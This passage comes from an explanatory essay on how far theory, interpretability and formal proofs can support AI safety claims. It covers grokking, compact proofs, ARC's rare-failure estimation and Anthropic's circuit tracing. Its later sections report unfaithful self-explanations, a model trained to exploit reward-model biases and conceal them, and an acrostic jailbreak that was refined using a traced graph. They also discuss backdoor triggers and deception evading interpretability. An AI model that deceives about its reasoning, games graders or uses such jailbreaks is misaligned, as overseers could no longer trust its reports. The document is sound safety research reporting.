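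Worden underestimates what tests can show without a theory. If the 120 tests are a random sample of the questions people will ask, the rule of three puts the calculator's error rate below about 2.5% with 95% confidence, although the tests can't rule out any particular error.

A system with a huge number of parts can still follow simple laws. Nobody can track every molecule in a gas, but the ideal gas law relates its pressure, volume and temperature. Simon and colleagues use this comparison, and the results on loss and sharpness suggest that networks follow some laws of this kind. But the laws known for networks can't be used to find the inputs that lead to a harmful answer, just as the gas law can't be used to find a single molecule. Worden is therefore wrong that nothing general can be predicted about a large network, but right that nobody has the kind of theory a strong safety claim would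 need.

### What a mature theory would add to safety claims

A mature learning mechanics would help most with claims about averages. A developer could calculate a model's loss before training it, with a known error, and check whether the theory applies to the planned run. This would help less with a claim that the model lacks some dangerous skill, because the developer would still have to know which skills come with a given loss. It would add little to a claim that a failure is very rare or never happens, because such failures hardly affect the average loss.

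The success of μP doesn't mean that small models can be used to predict how large ones behave. Yang, Hu and colleagues point out that the method is useful only because the best settings stop changing at a fairly small width, while what the network computes keeps changing. If the small model already did everything the large one does, there would be no reason to train the large one.

Theory could also support safety claims by testing the assumptions behind other methods. Persona vectors, for example, work only if a trait corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will show when assumptions like this hold. Developers would then know when to trust such a measurement, but they would still have to make it on the model they want to release.

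## Deriving a network's behavior from its weights

Learning mechanics describes training in general, but a company releases one particular network. The company has all of that network's weights, which together with the input determine the probability of every possible answer. So researchers could, in principle, work out how the network will behave without testing it. So far they have done this in detail only for very small networks.

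### Addition on a circle

One of the best understood networks adds two numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the network's method from its weights.

The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, but it has only one layer. An attention step combines information from the input's tokens, and 512 neurons then process the result. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the group trained the network on 30% of them. The network first memorized the answers to those questions and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it quickly learned to answer nearly all the others too. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

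The finished network adds numbers as follows.

1. The embedding table places each number on a circle. The number a goes to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. The network stores this point as cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. The attention step and the neurons add the two angles, using the formula cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine.
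3. For every possible answer c, the output layer computes the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.
4. The network does this at five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

Wrapping around the circle does the subtraction. At k = 1, 100 is 100/113 of a turn and 50 is 50/113 of a turn. Together they make one full turn plus 37/113, which is the position of 37.

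A single frequency doesn't separate the right answer well from the wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. But it scores much lower at some of the other frequencies, so if all five count equally, its total is 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

The group tested its explanation, because a network can have waves in its weights without using them. The embedding table contained strong waves at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and the rest of the network used five of those six. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula made of sines and cosines at a single frequency. The sum in step 4 accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

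The group also tested the effects of changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the parts the explanation left out had been slightly harmful. Replacing the outputs of the 433 neurons with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy.

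This explanation let the group trace how the skill had developed. The circular method grew steadily between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass through the data, while the loss on new questions stayed flat. Performance on those questions jumped afterwards, when weight decay removed the memorized answers. But the group could measure the hidden progress only because it knew which frequencies the finished network used, and it could not predict when the jump would come.

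An explanation of one network may also be wrong for another that does the same task equally well. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the hyperparameters can change the method a network learns. Some networks use the pizza method, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles as the clock method described above does. The average of two points on opposite sides of a circle lies near its center and has no clear direction, so at any one frequency the pizza method fails for some pairs of numbers. Theorists are beginning to explain how such methods arise. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyzes how training produces the circular patterns from random weights in a two-layer network.

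### Proofs that use an explanation

A computer can try all 12,769 questions on the addition network in moments, so predicting its answers doesn't require an explanation of how it works. Explanations become useful when there are too many inputs to try. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) showed how to turn an explanation of a network into a proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy.

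They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. These networks have an attention step but no layer of neurons. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to test every one and measure the true accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the networks.

The attention step in these networks gives more weight to larger numbers, and the network then copies the number with the most weight. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 52 gets about 12 times as much weight as 50. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

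The group wrote 102 kinds of proof that use this explanation to different degrees. The table shows four of them.

| How the proof works | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 3 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst of them | 2 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
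| The same, but with a cruder way of combining the worst cases | 2 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |

The proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy relies on the fact that if one of these networks answers correctly on the simpler inputs, it must also answer correctly on inputs that mix their numbers. This proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The shorter proofs lose much more accuracy, and some of the others guarantee only 0.0003%, which is too low to be useful.

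The guarantee gets weaker because a proof must cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an approximation leaves 10,000 errors of size 0.01. Like the random products in an untrained network, they may mostly cancel and add up to about 1, but unless something rules out their all having the same sign, the proof must allow for a total of 100. In a network with several steps, these allowances also multiply. In one case, the group's limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing.

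The crude method in the last row of the table goes wrong in a similar way. It finds the worst value of each part of the calculation separately, even when no single input produces those values together.

Proofs of this kind test an explanation strictly. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tried the method on 100 networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. The proof guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half of the networks, but could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% for the rest. Many of the remaining networks worked differently from how the explanation described, which ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed.

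Researchers have also extended the proofs to networks with a layer of neurons. Nanda and colleagues had identified what goes into the neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for networks that use the pizza method. They found that the neurons together approximate an integral:

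∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve, and the total is proportional to the score in step 3. With this formula, the group could calculate an upper limit on the neurons' error from their weights alone, without running the network on every pair of numbers.

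Language models are much harder. Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this. The method uses a crosscoder, which is similar to the sparse autoencoder that OpenAI used but describes several layers with one set of features. When applied to a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, it gave a meaningful bound for single layers of neurons but not for the whole model. The proof treats each neuron's value as if one feature determined it, but the strongest feature accounted for only about 30% of the value on average. Training the crosscoder to concentrate on one feature per neuron raised that share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, but the bound for the whole model was still not meaningful.

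Even a successful proof of this type supports only a claim about an average. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% on 16.8 million inputs allows almost 790,000 wrong answers, and the proof doesn't identify them.

### Best guesses in place of worst cases

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, wants to replace the worst case with a best guess. It calls the reasoning behind such a guess a heuristic argument, which assumes that quantities are unrelated unless there is a known reason why they are related. For the 10,000 small errors above, the estimated total would be about 1, compared with a worst case of 100. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be wrong, and someone who learns more about the network may have to revise the estimate.

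The Alignment Research Center's main aim is to estimate the probability of disasters too rare to show up in tests. Its *Competing with sampling* describes a detector that marks each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Developers would look for the kinds of input that make a catastrophic output most likely and train the model to avoid producing one. To do this, they need to know the chance of a catastrophe, and testing random inputs is far too slow if that chance is tiny.

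Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions are all true, and each is true for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all three are true is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing this happen once would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately, which takes only about three million inputs in total.

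The calculation fails if the conditions are related, as with Butler and Finelli's voting programs. If two of the conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻¹², a million times higher than calculated. The estimator therefore has to determine from the network's structure whether the conditions are independent.

The center calls this mechanistic estimation. Sampling means running the network on random inputs and assuming that the others are similar. Mechanistic estimation means deducing the average output from the weights. Suppose there is a simple argument that a network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling gives 1. A mechanistic estimator counts those 100 outputs but still uses an average of 0 for all the other inputs, because it has no structural reason to use another value. If the output is always 1, there should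 be an explanation, and the estimator needs to have it.

These explanations are meant for a computer to use in calculating an estimate, so they could be as long as the network's list of weights and just as hard to read. Most interpretability research instead looks for partial explanations that a person can understand.

### The matching sampling principle

Sampling works for any network, whatever its structure, so the center uses it as the standard to beat. With N random inputs, the average squared error of a sampling estimate is the variance of the network's output divided by N. The center's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that mechanistic estimation can always do at least as well:

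- For every network design, there is a mechanistic estimator.
- For every setting of the weights, there is an explanation that is at most about as long as the list of weights.
- Given this explanation and about as much computation as N runs of the network, the estimator's average squared error is no larger than that of sampling with N inputs.

An explanation could give the right answer just by containing it. To prevent this, the center splits the network's input into two parts and asks for the average output given a randomly chosen value of one part, called the context. There are too many contexts for an explanation to list the answer for each.

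The reason to believe the principle is that surprising averages should have causes. Suppose a program answers yes or no to strings of 100 bits, and by a simple argument it should say yes half the time, but it actually says yes 49% of the time. If the difference is too large to be chance, something in the program must cause it. Perhaps several parts of the program reuse the same bits, so their results are related. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the program says yes to 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation would then be that only ten bits matter, and the estimator would try all the combinations of those bits.

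If mechanistic estimation can match sampling even on networks with little structure, the center expects it to do far better on trained networks, which have a lot. For practical use, someone must also be able to find the explanation, so the principle has a second version, in which a program can build the explanation during training in about the time the training takes. This would roughly double the cost of making a model.

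The principle is still a conjecture, and "mechanistic" has no formal definition yet. The principle is also very bold, because it implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play a game, as Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*.

### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues, who work at the center, tested the idea on multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of layers of neurons. They gave the networks random weights and did not train them. The task was to estimate each network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve.

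The method, cumulant propagation, works through the network one layer at a time, tracking the cumulants of the neurons' values, which summarize how those values are distributed over all possible inputs. First-order cumulants are the averages. Second-order cumulants are the variances and the covariances, which show how strongly two neurons vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how the distribution departs from a bell curve, and they are all zero if it doesn't.

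1. Start with the inputs. Each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and all other cumulants are zero.
2. Calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums in the next layer. There is an exact rule for this.
3. Estimate how the cumulants change when the network replaces negative sums with zero. This step uses a series of polynomials and drops the terms that are too small to matter.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer. The first-order cumulant of the output is the estimate.

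For example, a network might have two inputs, x and y, and two neurons that compute 3x + 4y and 4x − 3y. Each sum has a variance of 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. Each sum follows a bell curve, and replacing the negative half with zero leaves an average of 0.399 standard deviations, or 1.99. If the output is the first neuron minus half the second, its average is 1.99 − 1.00, or about 1.0. Estimating this average to within about 0.01 by sampling would take about 100,000 random inputs.

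In this small example the calculation is exact. In deeper networks, the values after step 3 no longer follow a bell curve. The next layer adds up many of these values, and the sums are again close to a bell curve. The higher-order cumulants measure the remaining difference. Tracking more of them gives a better estimate but takes more computation. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 averages, about 33,000 variances and covariances, and about 2.8 million third-order cumulants. The group found a compact way to store the cumulants of third and higher order, which speeds up the method by a factor roughly equal to the width.

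Wu and colleagues proved that their method needs less computation than sampling to reach a given small error, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof applies when the number of layers is fixed and the width is large enough, and it assumes the network uses polynomials instead of the usual function, which replaces negative values with zero. The proof doesn't give the size of the advantage at any particular width, so they also ran experiments with the usual function.

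At a width of 256, the advantage depended on the number of hidden layers. With two layers, the best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error for the same amount of computation. With four, they usually did 10 to 100 times better than sampling, and in some cases they matched its error with less than a hundredth of the operations. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they included fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but in running time the method was often slower than sampling because the group had made little effort to optimize the program.

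The group also estimated the probability that an output would exceed a high threshold. Sampling with N inputs is worse than guessing zero when the true probability is below 1/N. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the new method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000, which is 100 times below the sampling limit of 1/5,695. It remained better than the four alternatives tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below that limit. The method doesn't run the network, whereas extreme-value forecasts and importance sampling have to run it many times to estimate a rare failure.

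### Why trained networks are harder

All of these results are for untrained networks, which can't do anything useful. Nobody has used the method to estimate the probability of a failure in a language model.

The method relies on the weights being random. When weights are independent, the sums in each layer stay close to a bell curve, and a few low-order cumulants describe them well. Training adjusts the weights together, so particular combinations of many neurons carry information. In the addition network, for example, groups of neurons work at the same frequency. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that some high-order cumulants can then become important. There are far too many to track them all, so the estimator needs advice about which ones matter. The center hopes to update this advice at every training step. It compares its plan to a proof by induction,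 with random networks as part of the starting case and the update as the much harder step from one case to the next.

Inputs are another difficulty because nobody has a formula for the messages people send to a chatbot, whereas a formula describes a bell curve exactly.

In 2025 the center reported substantial but incomplete progress on trained networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the final set of weights. It has also gone back to a simpler problem, networks with random weights. Jacob Hilton, the center's vice president of research, says in the talk *Low probability estimation* that the team made this move after its earlier experiments on rare outputs. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to improve on the center's method for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The contest uses networks of width 256 with eight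 layers, a depth at which the center's method struggled.

The Alignment Research Center itself refers readers to a detailed critique by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there. Matolcsi sees three main obstacles:

- Some of what a model learns has no deeper explanation. "Barack" often comes before "Obama" because of a fact about the world, and a program that looks for structure could waste its effort on millions of such facts.
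- The center also wants to detect when a model produces a good-looking output for an unusual reason. But an honest model also does unusual things in new situations, and a model that was deceptive throughout training would show no change.
- A model could misbehave only after seeing something practically impossible to produce by chance, such as the factors of a 617-digit number that nobody has been able to factor. Its estimated probability of misbehaving on random inputs would be almost zero, but the danger would become real as soon as someone found the factors.

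Such a trigger would be an extreme case of distribution shift, so even a perfect estimate for random inputs would be falsely reassuring. Matolcsi thinks the chance that the whole plan succeeds is close to zero. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, replies that earlier public discussions, including Matolcsi's, leave out much of what is now central to its work.

Later in 2026 Paul Christiano, who founded the center, returned to lead it. He considers its plan the most promising backup if current methods of aligning AI stop working, but gives it only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The plan assumes that everything a network does has an explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely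 than not. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks the center has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

### Proofs about effects on the world

Even a perfect account of a network's outputs would leave open what those outputs do in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework for proving that a whole AI system is safe. It has three parts:

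- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may give a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

This approach doesn't require anyone to understand the network. For example, a neural network could propose a plan for running a power grid, along with a proof that no line will overload. Checking a proof can be easy even when finding it was very hard, so a small, well-tested program could check this one before the plan takes effect. If the check failed, a simpler control system could take over.

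Critics object that such a proof applies only to the world model, which may differ from the world. A formal check might have caught the miscalculations behind the bridge collapse in Miami, but no check of the mathematics can reveal a load the designers left out. On this view, any statement about a physical system is an estimate, however rigorous the proof, and engineers mostly base such estimates on experience with similar systems.

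For example, a programmer can prove that a program never changes a certain piece of data, assuming that memory cells keep their values until the program writes to them. An attack called Rowhammer breaks this assumption by reading certain cells so often that electrical interference changes the values of nearby cells. The data can then change even though the proof's reasoning is correct. Attackers have used Rowhammer to steal secret keys.

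Supporters reply that engineers already handle this problem by using several layers of models. Chip designers treat circuits as digital, which they justify with a model of the chip's layout, and they justify that model with the physics of its materials. When an attack exploits a lower layer, engineers can extend the model to cover the attack. For Rowhammer, they could describe which patterns of memory reads are dangerous and prove that a program never uses them. Supporters add that a rough model may be good enough against ordinary human attackers, but a powerful AI would search for every weakness in it. They see this as a reason to make models more precise and proofs more common.

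Both sides have a point, but a calculation shows how much depends on the world model. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a disaster to one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the world model is seriously wrong, in which case the chance of a disaster is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the proven limit. Testing the world model could change this estimate, while a stronger proof would hardly affect it.

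How useful a proof is therefore depends on its subject. People design software and digital circuits to follow exact rules, so the world model can be nearly complete. It is much harder to prove that a language model cannot guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The specification would have to define what counts as guidance, and the world model would have to describe what the novice already knows, what other help is available and how the chemistry could go wrong.

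An advantage of a proof is that its assumptions are explicit, like the conditions for the beam formula. Operators can compare the world model's predictions with measurements while the system runs, and switch to a safer mode when the two begin to differ. This warns them only if they measure the right things and the difference appears before the harm does.

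## Tracing how large language models reach their answers

Researchers have fully explained only very small networks. For commercial models, they attempt the narrower task of tracing how the model reached one particular answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers that do this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then its lightweight model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to poems, sums, medical questions and other prompts.

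Tracing how a model reached an answer might explain that answer, or predict what will happen if someone changes the network or the prompt. Many safety claims need something stronger, a limit on what the model will do with inputs nobody has tried.

### Building a readable substitute

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so examining them one at a time explains little. Anthropic therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's layers of neurons. Like OpenAI's sparse autoencoder, it describes each token with a small fraction of the features in a large dictionary, on average about 235 out of 30 million. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. For example, one feature responds to Texas, and another makes the word "Austin" more likely.

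Tracing an answer takes four steps.

1. Run the model on the prompt and replace its neurons with the features. Keep the original attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the original numbers, add a correction, so that the substitute gives exactly the same output for this prompt.
2. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5, it adds 1 to the input of "Texas". Because the attention patterns stay fixed, all the contributions simply add up.
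3. Draw the result as a graph, remove the parts that hardly affect the answer, and group similar features by hand. Removing 90% of the parts typically costs about 20% of the explained behavior.
4. Change a group of features in the original model, and check whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

The last step matters because the substitute could reach the same answer as the model by a different route. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the group suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

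### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95. It computes the approximate size of the answer and its last digit separately, and the graph shows no sign of the method children learn at school. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On another, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

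The "6 + 9" feature works like an entry in a memorized table. A feature adds a contribution from each of the two numbers and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. A single feature that detected every sum of 5 would have to respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its totals for those two pairs add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it would also respond to at least one of these, although their sums are 4 and 6. To avoid such mistakes, the network needs an intermediate step that detects particular pairs.

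Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the activation of one group of features at a time. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", the whole last-digit path weakened, while the path for approximate size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which path would change, but not the exact answer.

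Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the graph for the same conversation showed the two paths described above. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to add in one way and learned to describe addition in another, by imitating explanations in its training text that people had written about their own methods.

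A model's account of its reasoning can also hide that it started from the user's answer. The group asked Haiku for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute internally, and told it what answer the user had found. Haiku wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the graph showed it working backwards from the user's answer to an intermediate step that would produce it. When the group changed the suggested answer, Haiku's written steps consistently ended at the new one.

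### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the language model Haiku considers possible rhymes before it starts a line of verse, even though it produces one token at a time. They gave it a line ending in "grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Changing these features at any other token had no effect.

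The group then took 25 random poems and switched on the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended its next line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. This is better evidence than a single couplet because the group predicted results for poems it had not used to find the mechanism. But the group found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

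### What the substitute leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these explain only a small part of what the model does.

The transcoder's reconstruction of Haiku's layers has an average error of 21.7%. Corrections hide this error in any single graph, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran a substitute without the corrections, using a smaller 18-layer model whose transcoder had an error of 11.5%. The substitute chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test excluded the easiest prompts, using only those that the original had answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

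Some of the gaps matter for safety. The group hid a request for password-stealing software in erratic capital letters and misspellings, and Haiku refused. The graph for the disguised words consisted almost entirely of corrections, so nobody could trace how the model had recognized the request. The transcoder handles unusual inputs poorly because it was trained on ordinary text, and attackers are likely to try such inputs.

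The method also takes attention patterns as given rather than explaining them. When Haiku picked option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the choice to a feature marking B as the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The graph also leaves out inactive features, even though a dangerous answer may depend on a refusal feature that failed to activate.

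### From one prompt to others

Each graph describes one prompt, because the attention patterns and corrections differ between prompts. But some features do the same job in many places. The "6 + 9" feature was also active in academic citations and in tables of astronomical measurements where predicting the next number required adding 6 and 9. In one citation, the model had to give the year of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. The correct year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced "6 + 9" with "9 + 9", the model wrote 1998.

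Other features are narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and no feature was active in all of them. Someone who found a "say 'during'" feature in one prompt and monitored only that feature would have missed at least one of the other prompts. Relying on a single feature labelled "deception" could be a serious mistake for the same reason.

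An explanation can also suggest how the model will respond to a new prompt. One trick for getting around safety training is to hide a forbidden word in the first letters of other words. Haiku spelled out the word and began to give instructions, then refused at the start of its next sentence. The graph suggested that a refusal is more likely at the beginning of a sentence, so the group told the model not to use punctuation, and the trick worked somewhat better. The graph had pointed to a real weakness, though it did not show the main mechanism, which ran through attention.

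Checking many prompts this way is slow because a trained person needs one or two hours to understand a typical graph when the method works, and more to test it. According to the November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, training a transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of GPU-hours. Outsiders can still try the method on open models with one to four billion parameters, using software that several groups have released and that Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe.

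### Explaining, predicting and setting limits

Circuit tracing has partly explained answers after the fact, for a minority of prompts. It can also roughly predict what a change to the network will do. Across many pairs of features, the influence of one feature on the other in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second of switching off the first. Predictions get worse in layers further from the change. One layer after a change, the original network and its substitute had shifted in similar directions, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

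The tests on individual examples were also fairly lenient. The researchers usually changed several features at once, checked whether the effects went in the right direction, and made the change at whichever layer gave the largest effect. An engineering formula would also predict the size of the effect, such as how far a beam will sag under a given load.

Nobody has used these graphs to set bounds on what a large language model will do with untested inputs. To do so, researchers would have to account for every attention pattern the model might produce and the worst effect the corrections could have. They have done something similar only for tiny networks, using the compact proofs described earlier.

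### Networks trained to be readable

Developers could avoid needing a substitute by training a network that people can read directly. Barez and colleagues describe a method by Gao and colleagues that makes most of a transformer's weights exactly zero. After each training step, the program keeps only the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. It gradually reduces the number it keeps. In the sparsest networks, fewer than 1% of the weights remain nonzero, so each neuron receives input from only a few others.

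In these networks, the circuit for a given skill (the connected parts that carry it out) is much smaller. Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by fixing the output of some parts at its average value, which removes any information it carried. The skill was lost when they did this to the circuit, but survived when they did it to everything else. Small circuits in ordinary networks rarely pass both tests. Barez and colleagues say that circuits in ordinary networks typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in a behavior.

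Sparse networks perform worse than ordinary ones and take far more computation to train. Making them larger narrows the performance gap, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, has 70 billion weights, roughly a thousand times as many.

Sparse attention may be more practical, because developers can add it to a finished model. Draye and colleagues fine-tuned a language model until each of its attention steps drew on only a few tokens. The model's performance stayed close to the original's, and its graphs became simpler. Developers relying on those graphs would have to release the fine-tuned version, because the graphs wouldn't describe the original.

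### Searching for a planted flaw

Nobody knows all the flaws in a commercial model, so researchers also test their tools on models with flaws they planted themselves. Lindsey and colleagues studied one that Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden goal. It exploited supposed biases in reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because its training data described a grader that scored recipes higher if they contained chocolate. It also acted on biases that its training data described but that it had never practiced exploiting, such as a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Marks and colleagues had also trained it not to mention any of this when asked.

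A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations the group tried, but in only one of 100 cases when the same text appeared outside a conversation. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of starting the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. But the model recommended chocolate mainly through other connections, which training had built separately, so tracing only the bias features would have missed most of the cause. The researchers also knew about the goal before they started, which made the features much easier to recognize.

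A blind audit removes that advantage. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), describes one in which a "red team" planted a problem in a model and several "blue teams" had to work out what it was. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This is a fairer test because the red team knows the answer and can score the others. But the blue teams knew there was something to find, whereas people checking a new model don't. An audit also tests the whole investigation, including ordinary questioning of the model, so success can't be credited to interpretability alone.

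### Can interpretability rule out deception?

Amodei argues that a model's behavior is poor evidence of its honesty, because a deceptive model would behave well when questioned. Looking inside the model could provide the missing evidence. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also expected interpretability to become something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful systems might arrive first.

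Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, the first author of the study of the addition network, once held a similar view. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that critics of behavioral tests haven't held interpretability to the same standard. Current tools miss things, and nobody has correct answers to check their results against. Models also seem to contain many messy, half-learned rules beside the clean mechanisms researchers like to study. A capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them. Above all, proving that a model has no deceptive mechanism is much harder than finding one.

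Barez and colleagues add that the model can contain a mechanism that the substitute lacks, because the two may compute the same output differently. They advise researchers to state exactly which parts they searched instead of writing that no deceptive circuit exists.

One reply to Nanda's post suggests a way to avoid having to prove a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another commenter answered that existing explanations cover at most 20 to 50% of the small parts of a model they try to explain. Nanda accepted that the idea might help if it were feasible, but warned that the exact values of the features could carry information missing from their labels. The closest thing to a trial so far is the 18-layer substitute that ran without corrections, and its output differed from the original's on half of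 the test prompts.

A different reply is that developers don't need a complete search. As models improve, they may tend to become either steadily more deceptive or steadily more honest, so it would be enough to know which way they are heading. That would be much easier to measure, but it assumes that there are only these two paths, and it requires a measure of deception that stays valid from one model to the next.

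Amodei's and Nanda's predictions are partly compatible, since a tool could find most problems and still be unable to rule out deception. Nanda wants to keep interpretability as one safeguard among several. Simple probes use little enough computing power to run all the time, and they may catch failures that behavioral tests miss. Barez and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used a model's activations to detect planted deceptive behavior that standard tests had missed. Nanda also leaves open the possibility that large numbers of AI researchers could make progress he can't foresee. But according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the field probably won't achieve its most ambitious goal, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

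The evidence on ruling out deception favors Nanda. Lindsey and colleagues, who built the tools, say a search that finds nothing would justify only a "very modest update" towards believing a model is safe. The size of that update depends on how often the search finds a problem when one exists. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that the search never raises a false alarm.

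| Chance that the search finds a real problem | Chance that the model is dangerous after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Blind audits can measure the figure in the left-hand column. By the rule of three, teams would have to find every planted flaw in about 300 audits to support a detection rate of 99%. The planted flaws would also have to be as hard to find as those that arise by accident in training.

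## A company's claim that its models pose low risk

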